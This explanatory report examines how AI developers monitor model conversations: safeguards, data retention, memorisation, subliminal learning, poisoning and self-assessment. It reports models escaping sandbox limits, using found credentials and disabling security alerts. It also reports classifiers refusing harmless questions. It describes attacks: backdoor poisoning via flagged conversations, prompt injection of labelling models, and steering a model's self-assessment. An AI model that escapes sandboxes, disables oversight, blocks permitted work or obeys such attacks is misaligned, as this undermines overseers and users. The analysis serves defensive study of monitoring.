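The 2026 incidents include no documented theft of stored conversations by this method. But models did reach outside systems by routes their developers had thought were closed, which is the step a developer would most need to prevent.

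### Which safeguards do developers use?

Cutting off the network is the best documented safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic also asks the organizations that test its pre-release models to do the same for cybersecurity tests, except for the connection to the model itself, and to check the configuration before each test. The check is needed because, in the July incidents, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

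The same document describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built this classifier for tests and has put a similar one into some training environments. Either could be adapted to stop an investigator from sending data out, but Anthropic does not describe that use.

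Scoped credentials limit what the agent can open. An agent investigating forged licences might receive a temporary key to one month's flagged conversations instead of a permanent key to the whole store. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, and it asks outside testers to keep their access keys outside the test environment. These measures matter because models sometimes use whatever credentials they find. Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it found during its exercise, and OpenAI's auditors have seen models use other people's credentials.

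Logging makes it possible to reconstruct what an agent searched for and opened. Anthropic monitors most internal use of its frontier agents after the fact, but coverage has had gaps. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among the problems disclosed in the company's August report. The agent also must not be able to interfere with the log. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it thought the instruction covered the alerts.

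There is much less evidence of query limits or of human approval before an agent opens raw text. Anthropic's July and August posts don't mention either, and neither does OpenAI's account of its auditors. In the computer-use monitoring that Anthropic describes, human review comes only after models have read the interactions.

Writing such rules into the agent's prompt would be a poor substitute for enforcing them in software. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were off limits, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came after the reminder. The model was in the middle of an attack, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary investigation. But an investigation can last hundreds of turns, which would put the prompt much further back than three turns.

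Having a person approve each transcript separately would be safe but often impractical. At ten seconds per decision, she would need about 13 working years to approve the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed in September. To judge a difficult request, she might also have to read the conversation herself, which would undo the privacy benefit of using a model. It would be more practical for her to approve a plan for each search that specifies the question, the set of conversations and the kind of output. Software would then restrict the agent to that plan, and the agent would need her approval again before following a lead to the nurse's other account.

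## Does anything the monitoring models read persist after the run?

A model call doesn't change the weights, so the worker model retains nothing it reads. But the software around the model saves the records the pipeline exists to produce.

After a Clio run that included the nurse's letter, the developer's systems may hold a summary of her conversation, a score for how concerning it was, and the name and description of her cluster. If a classifier flagged the conversation, investigators may also have the full transcript. An investigator agent can leave more, because a complete log of its work contains every passage it opened. It may also leave notes, which give a model a kind of memory without changing its weights. If the software loads those notes into the agent's context window the next day, the agent starts with whatever it wrote about the nurse.

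A stored file affects a later model call only if software puts it into the input, and the developer can delete it. Training a new model on the file is harder to reverse, because some of the file's content may end up in the weights and would remain there after the developer deletes the file.

### How long the records last

The companies publish retention periods mostly for conversations, and little about how long they keep what models write about those conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses and the API.

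| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Prompts and answers sent through the API | Up to 30 days |
| Chat in the training pipeline, if a consumer allows training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Feedback and the data submitted with it | 5 years |
| Chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

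Anthropic can keep any of these for longer if the law requires it or to enforce its rules.

So a safety score can be kept for five years after the conversation it describes is deleted. Anthropic's classifiers have wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, so they could plausibly flag the nurse's application letter too. If nobody noticed the mistake, the company could delete her letter after two years but keep the score, and the text that would show the score was wrong would be gone.

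Neither page gives a retention period for Clio's summaries or cluster descriptions. Anthropic reserves the right to keep anonymized or de-identified data for longer for research and statistics (for businesses, only if the contract allows it), and this presumably covers cluster descriptions. It is less clear whether it covers the summaries from safety runs, because authorized staff can link them to accounts. The two pages also don't mention agents' notes.

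Other companies also delete conversations on a schedule, with exceptions. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat or has legal or security reasons to keep it. Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even if the user has turned off "Keep activity". The exception for de-identified data matters most for monitoring, because a copy without the nurse's name and account can remain after she deletes the original.

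### Thirty days for the most capable models

Anthropic ended its no-storage option for business customers on its most capable models, which it calls covered models, because it wanted to monitor them across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage from 9 June 2026. The Indian Express dates the change to July, but Anthropic's own page is the better authority, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the same June date for designating the first two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In April, Anthropic had reported finishing an internal study of how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

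The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. For the customers it did affect, it created a pooled store of conversations so that classifiers could analyze many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and a system that deletes each request immediately can't detect the series.

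By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them under certain conditions, for example after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Despite the headline, retention is still the default. Anthropic has begun to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with storage in a customer-controlled cloud account. OpenAI previewed a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Anthropic softens its data retention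 policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers can now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Eligible customers can also use the Fable models without any storage for a limited time, while live classifiers still check their traffic.

Customer-held storage mainly changes who holds the records and has less effect on what the monitor reads. An automated system can still compare a month of one company's requests, but those requests are no longer stored with other customers' requests.

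### From monitoring records to training data

The most direct route into training bypasses the monitoring pipeline. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats if their settings allow it, including older chats they resume after turning the setting on. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also let consumers opt out of training. If the nurse allows training, a later model may process a de-identified copy of her whole letter, even though Clio's summary left out her name. If she changes her mind, Anthropic stops using her chats for future training but does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs already under way. The companies do not disclose in their policies what share of eligible conversations they train on, or whether monitoring labels help decide which ones.

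Anthropic can train models on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out. Its privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, allows the use of these conversations for "model improvement" with safety-related aims. An obvious use is to train the next safety classifier on examples that the current one caught. But the clause is not limited to classifiers, and safety research could also involve training a version of Claude. Anthropic has not made public how many flagged conversations it uses, or in which models.

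Businesses have a stronger promise. In the statement that Willing quotes, Anthropic said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. Its pledge about the 30-day data is slightly less clear. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, citing CNBC, says Anthropic would not use the data for any purpose unrelated to safety, including model training. This could rule out all training or still allow Anthropic to train a safety classifier.

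Labels can also become training data. A developer can have a large model label thousands of conversations and then train a small, cheap one to produce the same labels, a standard technique called distillation. The small model learns to output the labels, not the conversations' full text. It would also inherit the large model's mistakes, so if the labels treat CVs as suspicious, it will learn to flag CVs. Anthropic's retention terms allow it to keep safety scores for years and don't restrict their use in training, but it is unclear whether Anthropic trains any of its monitors on them.

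Developers also turn real traffic into tests. OpenAI does this in its alignment tests, and Anthropic has similarly tested models on older conversations. Testing a model does not change its weights, but the conversations can still end up in a later model's training data if the developer trains on records of the test or includes the test set by mistake. A developer that repeatedly adjusts its model to improve the score also lets the test conversations influence training, though this conveys very little about any one of them. The companies have not published how long they keep these test sets or whether they remove conversations that users later delete.

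Published results probably reach later models more reliably than any of these internal records do. Anthropic publishes aggregate findings from Clio online, and AI developers train models on web text. A future model from any company may therefore learn what share of Claude's users wanted help with programming.

### How much a model can store

If a developer did train a model on stored conversations, the model could not retain them all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training hundreds of models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and their storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

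Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method on small models, with random labels, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. These figures give only a rough scale because they come from different kinds of data and from models much smaller than today's frontier models.

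Imagine a model with a trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could store 3.6 trillion bits. If the 3 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 averaged 100 tokens, and each token took about 3 bits to store once a model knows the language well, one day's messages would need

\[
3\times 10^{9} \times 100 \times 3 = 9\times 10^{11}\ \text{bits}.
\]

The model would be full after four days, or in less than one day at 0.8 bits per parameter.

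By this calculation, a model can't remember the whole pooled store, but it could still remember a particular summary. A Clio run over 100,000 conversations produces about 10 million tokens of summaries, or 30 million bits on the same assumptions. About 8 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large model, could hold that. The nurse's summary is more likely to disappear because of how training works than because the model lacks capacity.

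In each training step, the software shows the model a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. A sentence that appears once contributes to one adjustment, along with everything else in the batch, and later adjustments for other texts can wipe out its effect. If a sentence appears 500 times, it pushes the weights in the same direction 500 times.

Averages show how little room there is for each single appearance. Suppose the trillion-parameter model trains once on 20 trillion tokens. If it spread its whole capacity evenly, it would have

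\[
\frac{3.6 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{20 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} = 0.18\ \text{bits per token}.
\]

The name of the nurse's hospital might take five tokens, so its share would be 0.9 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. But models don't spread their capacity evenly, and an unusual string can take up more than its share. Morris and colleagues also found that once the data exceeds a model's capacity, the model starts to learn general patterns and memorizes less of each example.

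Models seem to need many exposures to learn facts reliably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

Some details repeat across conversations. A company that builds a product on a chatbot sends the same standing instructions with every request, and a job seeker may paste the same CV into dozens of chats. Removing duplicates before training reduces the repetition, but it can miss copies that differ by a few words. Training a classifier on flagged conversations can also create repetition, because the collection is small and the developer may train on it several times. A classifier that returns only a score is unlikely to reveal a stored sentence, so the same sentence would be a greater concern in a model that writes text.

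### Text that production models have recited

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested what commercial models retain by getting them to reproduce training data. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model produced at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, that exactly matched text in the training data. OpenAI and Google don't publish that data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of internet text. This method undercounts memorized passages. They recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 and 23 from Gemini for $113. Some of the ChatGPT passages contained personal information.

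With simple prompts, only 0.02% of the output from one ChatGPT model was memorized text. For a related model that OpenAI had not trained as a chatbot, the figure was at least 0.85%. A chatbot that rarely repeats its training data may therefore have memorized much more of it than users see.

These experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, but later models also reproduced long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In the best runs, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking of the models. Most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, even though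 they chose mostly books that an open model was already known to have memorized.

A famous novel is copied and quoted many times online, whereas a summary of the nurse's conversation might appear in training data only once. The recovered books are consistent with repetition causing memorization, but neither study measured how often each text appeared in the training data.

Neither study tested private conversations. An outsider would struggle to do so because she has no copy of the conversations to check the output against. A developer could run a test by adding invented conversations to the training data, some once and some a hundred times, and then trying to recover them from the trained model.

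The 50-token rule also leaves out short facts. If a later model completed a sentence about the nurse with the name of her illness, the test wouldn't count it. These experiments show that models retain long, widely copied texts after training, but they don't rule out that a model also retains a short private fact. Calculations based on model capacity and repetition give strong reason to think that a model won't retain a detail it saw only once, but they don't guarantee that.

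### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can acquire something from another model's output besides facts. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" through data that has no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic design:

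1. Instructions tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000.
3. They train the student on these numbers without showing it the instructions about the animal.
4. They ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and count how often it names the animal.

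Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate rose that high only when the test used the same system prompt as training, a standard sentence introducing the model as Qwen. With an empty system prompt, the trained model named the wolf in 12.9% of answers.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a cheap training method. LoRA leaves the original weights \(W_0\) alone and learns a correction that consists of two small matrices, \(A\) and \(B\):

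\[
W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.
\]

The rank \(r\) limits how complex the correction can be, and \(\alpha\) sets its strength. The effect on wolves was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. When the researchers trained all the weights directly, subliminal learning disappeared.

The effect is fragile, but it can still be strong. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested the student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student named the wolf in up to 97.9% of answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. The newer experiments therefore don't settle whether the effect would occur in a company's own training.

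Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student being trained from the same base model. One explanation is that the two models' internal features are then connected in the same way. If a preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, training the student to pick those numbers can strengthen the same preference in the student. A student trained from a different base model may not have that connection.

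### Labels from a biased monitor

Monitoring models mostly produce labels, so experiments with labels are more relevant than those with lists of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used a judge that compared pairs of answers and marked which was better. Although each mark conveys only one bit, a biased judge passed its trait to a neutral student that trained on the marks. The main experiments took the judge's choices from its internal probabilities, and the researchers made only preliminary tests of judges that write their verdicts. They left tests that pair student and judge models of different designs to future work.

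*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same idea with a judge that scores a student's answers while the student trains. Training can shift a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge, so the researchers ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights. In one run the judge's instructions favoured animal \(T\), such as elephants, and in the other they favoured animal \(E\). For each student, the researchers measured the margin \(B\), the log-probability of the name \(T\) minus that of \(E\). The transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

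\[
S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_T - \Delta B_E\right).
\]

Shifts common to both runs cancel out, leaving those the judges caused. According to the study, traits pass from judge to student through the scores. Its main judge was the student's own base model, the condition most favourable to transfer. A change in \(S\) is a change in probabilities, so the student may still give the same answers.

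Suppose a model that scores conversations for a developer has an unintended trait, such as a tendency to excuse misbehaviour by AI systems. If the developer uses its scores to train a new monitor from the same base model, these experiments suggest that the trait could pass to the new monitor, even through scores for conversations about cooking or algebra. A person who checked each score might find nothing wrong. Training the new monitor from a different base model would probably reduce the risk. A small monitor that learns from a frontier model's labels may already have a different base, but companies rarely publish how their models are related.

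The experiments do not show whether labels convey the content of conversations. In each case, the teacher or judge had its trait before it produced any data, and the student picked up a preference. A score from 1 to 5 does not reveal the nurse's illness to a student. Developers also have more ordinary errors to worry about. If a monitor systematically misjudges a topic, a model trained on its labels will openly copy the misjudgement, whatever its base model.

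### Planting text for a future model

A user who plants text in a conversation can try to influence a later model trained on it, as well as the monitor that reads it. Trying to influence the later model is data poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a certain trigger phrase appears in its input.

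Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models were not protected by the extra clean documents in their training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of the data that an attacker had to control fell to about a forty-third. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

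This is consistent with the argument that a model forgets a detail it has seen once, because the attacker repeats the same trigger and response across multiple documents. The trigger is also rare, so little else in the training data contradicts the lesson. The nurse's hospital appears only once in her summary, and nobody is trying to make a model remember it.

Ordinary users can submit such documents through consumer conversations. If the developer trains on a random selection, the attacker has to plant more documents, as in a Clio run. Filters and deduplication may also catch some of them.

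The attacker might prefer to target flagged conversations, because there are far fewer of them than there are conversations in the general training data, and she can get one flagged by writing something clearly prohibited. Suppose she wants the next classifier to ignore any message that contains a certain phrase. If she only puts the phrase into prohibited messages, the classifier will learn from correct labels that these messages are harmful. She also needs the labels to be wrong, which she might do by using prompt injection against the model that writes them. People who check a sample of the labels could notice this. Souly and colleagues did not test this sequence of steps, and their models were far smaller than today's frontier models, so the attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

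Training on summaries would be harder to poison, because a trigger works only if its wording remains after the extractor paraphrases the conversation. Annamalai and colleagues did get planted text through the extractor, but a backdoor would need the same phrase to remain in many summaries.

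## Should the monitoring be done by a small model or a frontier model?

A developer can run the same monitoring step on a small model or on a frontier model, one of its most capable current models. A small model is cheap enough to run on every conversation and is less able to pursue aims of its own, but it misses misuse that takes some understanding to recognize. A frontier model can recognize more of this misuse but costs more. If the same model also held the conversation, it may have the same flaw that let the misuse happen.

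### The price of a better reader

Clio uses a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, for nearly all the reading. Having Haiku read each conversation once accounts for $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 cost of a run over 100,000 conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which works only on the condensed material, cost 12 times as much per token. Using Sonnet to read the conversations would have raised the $45 to $540, or about half a cent per conversation, which is still cheap for a study of usage.

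Catching misuse costs more because the monitor has to read all the traffic rather than a sample. A single dangerous request matters even if it is one in a million. If each of the 3 billion messages ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025 had needed one call the size of Clio's extractor call, then at the same prices the small model would have cost $1.35 million a day and the larger one $16.2 million, or nearly $6 billion a year. A developer pays less than list price to run its own models, but the cost gap between the two models would remain large.

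The usual compromise is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap monitor costs \(c_s\) per conversation, the expensive one costs \(c_L\), and a share \(f\) of conversations goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

\[
c = c_s + f\,c_L.
\]

With Clio's prices and \(f = 2\%\), this costs about a tenth as much as running the larger model alone. But the cascade can't find anything that its first stage misses. If the small model forwards 60% of the misuse and the large one recognizes 95% of what it receives, the pair detects \(0.60 \times 0.95 = 57\%\), and even a perfect second stage would only raise this to 60%.

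A cascade works best when the thing it looks for leaves a simple trace, as internet access does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which a scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out the few transcripts that Claude needed to read. If a fraudster asks for help with polite business letters, a small model may not flag any of them because they contain no such trace.

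A developer can also use a larger model to review conversations after they happen. Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 133 million chats with contractors, and The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 then reviewed them and flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one in 111,000. At the conversation lengths assumed for Clio and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's old price, a review of that size would cost roughly $720,000. The developer can learn what went wrong from such a review, but it happens too late to withhold an answer.

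### Classifiers built for one job

Developers that want to block an answer before it reaches the user mostly rely on classifiers trained only for this purpose. Anthropic introduced its best-known ones, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. Its researchers start from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A language model writes prompts and answers for each kind, and the researchers vary them, for instance by translating or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules). They use this material to train one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. When a new threat appears, they can add it to the constitution and generate examples without waiting for real ones.

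The first version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. So even a monitor much smaller than the chatbot can require a lot of computing if it has to process everything the chatbot processes.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that reads the prompt and answer together and checks them in stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that the chatbot already computes as it reads and writes. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a separate classifier. Anthropic reported that the system added refusals on 0.05% of traffic and increased computing by about 1%. The probe is tiny, but it uses the frontier model's own processing of the text, so it gets some of the larger model's understanding with little extra computing.

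OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, receives a written policy along with the text to be judged, whereas Anthropic's classifiers learn their policy's rules during training. OpenAI's model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a label, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. The reasoning takes time and computing, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate.

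What a classifier's decision leads to also varies. At Anthropic, it can steer Claude's response or start action against the account.

False alarms are the main drawback of live blocking for users. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some harmless and low-risk requests that resemble dangerous ones. This "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. The margin is larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the 0.05% figure from January doesn't apply to Fable 5.

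Harmless questions sometimes triggered the safeguards. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" made the service switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted blocked answers as failures. The safeguards must have blocked about two in five of the questions.

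Scientists ask more such questions than most users do, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. But they show that a classifier can have a tiny average error rate and still be nearly unusable for people in one profession. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking, and said that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses.

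### How self-assessment works

Anthropic's newest method uses the frontier model itself as the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of a conversation immediately after each of its responses.

The software appends a short instruction to the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes an assessment with these fields:

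- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation of the assessment

The user does not see any of this monitoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic's method runs on a large part of Claude's traffic worldwide and on every Claude model released since Fable 5. It flags conversations for later investigation but doesn't block anything, so Anthropic still needs its live classifiers.

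Self-assessment is cheap because the server has already processed the conversation. The keys and values that the model computed while answering are still in the cache, and only the instruction and the assessment are new. A separate monitor has to process the conversation from the beginning. If it did so after every reply in a conversation of \(n\) exchanges with \(L\) tokens each, it would read

\[
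L + 2L + \dots + nL = \frac{L\,n(n+1)}{2}
\]

tokens in total. For 20 exchanges of 500 tokens, that is 105,000 tokens to monitor a conversation of 10,000. With an instruction of 30 tokens and an assessment of ten, self-assessment would add 800. A separate monitor could keep a cache of its own and read only the new text each time, but it would still have to process all 10,000 tokens once.

Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, puts self-assessment at about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% additional computing. Ten tokens are too few for a full explanation, so most assessments are presumably little more than a mark that the conversation is harmless. The newspaper compares the added computing with 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguard and up to 16% for OpenAI's. This comparison overstates the advantage of self-assessment,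 because the 24% matches the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 and not their successor, which uses much less computing. Self-assessment and the newest dedicated classifiers add about the same amount of computing.

Self-assessment changes very little about access, because the model receives one conversation that it has already read and nothing from other users. But the call does create a new record. If the nurse asks how much of a sedative would be fatal because she is worried about a patient's prescription, the developer may then hold a model's written explanation of why her conversation looked dangerous.

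### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier, a general-purpose model given written instructions for judging conversations but not trained as a classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% measures agreement between two models, so fraud that neither flags does not count as a miss. If the researchers also used the same classifier to decide which conversations were harmless, real misuse that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm. This matters because the method's main attraction is that it finds misuse other monitors don't.

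A false-positive rate of 1% also means more than it seems to when misuse is rare. If a share \(p\) of conversations is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

\[
\frac{0.78\,p}{0.78\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}.
\]

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, self-assessment would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Reviewers therefore need the priority score to begin with the cases most likely to be serious. Zhang and colleagues call the assessment "preliminary", which fits these numbers.

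If self-assessment raises a false alarm, the nurse still gets the answer that a live classifier would have blocked, but an employee is more likely to read the conversation.

Anthropic's researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and the model still detected 90% of such cases, according to Prothom Alo. This suggests that the method can detect more than the examples it was trained on. A dedicated classifier trained on a fixed list of harms would have more trouble with a harm missing from the list, though Anthropic's classifiers may also generalize to some extent. But a frontier model has already read about fraud and hacking in its general training, so a better test would use a form of misuse that nobody had described when the model was trained.

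The other result comes from real traffic, where Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone, self-assessment detected more than 100,000 instances of material relating to child sexual abuse connected with one customer, and that Anthropic informed the authorities. A Clio safety run, which looks for large clusters, might also have found a customer on that scale. But Clio's extractor was a small model, and a cluster helps investigators only if its summaries describe the harm.

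Model size seems to make a large difference. Press accounts of Anthropic's work put detection at about 16% for the smallest model and 96% for the largest. The top figure is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so it probably comes from another test or another model, and the exact numbers deserve less weight than the trend. Zhang and colleagues also say that assessments improve as the models do, which they present as an advantage because a model that is more useful to an attacker is then also a better monitor. A small classifier doesn't improve by itself when the company releases a new chatbot.

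The same finding weakens the case for running self-assessment on cheap models. Companies sell small models for work that may involve millions of requests from a single operator, and these models' self-assessments would be the least reliable. For that traffic, a separate monitor larger than the chatbot might catch more, but it could cost more than the chatbot.

### Can a persuaded model report on itself?

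If a user has talked a model into helping with something harmful, the same text may also lead the model to report nothing when it assesses its own conversation. O’Shei (2026) raises this objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. He argues that small moderation models reason poorly but are at least isolated from whatever convinced the main model to cooperate. Asking the same weights to review the exchange assumes that brief reflection will undo the attacker's influence. He expects companies to combine self-checks with fixed controls that the model "cannot talk itself out of".

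The objection conflates two things a monitor can share with the chatbot: its weights and the text it reads. Designs differ in how they separate the two.

| Monitor | Same weights as the chatbot? | Does it read the attacker's text? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Separate classifier that reads prompt and answer | No | Yes |
| Separate classifier that reads only the answer | No | Only what the answer repeats |
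| Fresh copy of the chatbot that reads extracts | Yes | Only what the extracts contain |

A separate classifier is less isolated than O'Shei suggests, unless it reads only the answer. If it also reads the prompt, the attacker's words enter its input, and prompt injection can work on it. An answer-only classifier avoids most of this risk but loses the context. An attacker can ask for the answer in code words, or in fragments that look harmless one by one, and only the prompt shows what they mean. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers read the prompt and answer together for this reason, which makes them less isolated.

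Anthropic's study of its own security incidents suggests that reading the same text as the monitored model can mislead a monitor more than sharing its weights. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation would have convinced a separate monitor that read it, but fresh copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't read it mostly recognized the signs of real systems. The copies had the same weights as the original, so the original was misled by the long record in its context window. This was only one incident, and the model misled itself rather than being jailbroken by a user, but the mechanism is similar.

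A jailbreak may not carry over to the model's later assessment of the conversation, because getting a model to write instructions for an attack is a different task from getting it to call the conversation harmless. For example, a model that has agreed to play a criminal in a story can still report, when it is then asked to assess the conversation, that the story contained working malware. Training for self-assessment can make such reports more likely by rewarding accuracy on conversations in which the model should have refused.

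An attacker who knows that the chatbot will later assess its own conversation can try to manipulate that assessment as well as the chatbot's replies. She might add that any later question about safety is part of the game and that the right answer is "harmless". She can also test whether this works by asking for a safety assessment at the end of a jailbroken conversation, since the monitor is the chatbot she is already talking to. Someone attacking a separate monitor has to guess how it will react or find out whether the developer sells access to it. Her test isn't exact, because she doesn't know Anthropic's wording and her request arrives as a user's message, but it is closer than most attackers of a hidden monitor can get.

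Press accounts also carry figures on how much protection remains when users attack deliberately. With no safeguard, attacks succeeded 79% of the time. With self-assessment as the only safeguard, the rate was 54%, and with a dedicated blocker it was 25%. Since self-assessment can't block, success in its case presumably means getting the harmful answer without raising a flag. If the attacks were the same in all three tests, self-assessment caught

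\[
\frac{79-54}{79} \approx 32\%
\]

of those that would otherwise have succeeded, and the dedicated blocker stopped about 68%.

On this reading, the objection is largely right about determined attackers. Self-assessment flags 94% of high-priority cases overall but only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded against the model, a selected group it had already failed to recognize or resist. The figures don't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared text, or show how a frontier model from another family would have done on the same conversations. Persuasion isn't total, though, because the model still reported some of these conversations right after giving in.

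According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an additional layer beside the company's other defences, which contradicts the suggestion that Claude is now the only check on its own conversations. Self-assessment still has this weakness, however, and its value depends on how much the other layers miss.

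### Combining monitors that fail differently

How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose self-assessment catches 78% of some kind of misuse and a dedicated classifier 60%. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch

\[
1 - (1-0.78)(1-0.60) \approx 91\%.
\]

If self-assessment already finds everything the classifier finds, the total stays at 78%. A weak monitor can therefore be worth running alongside a strong one if they make different mistakes. Anthropic found some large-scale misuse only through self-assessment, so the overlap there is incomplete, but this doesn't show how much the dedicated classifiers catch that self-assessment would miss.

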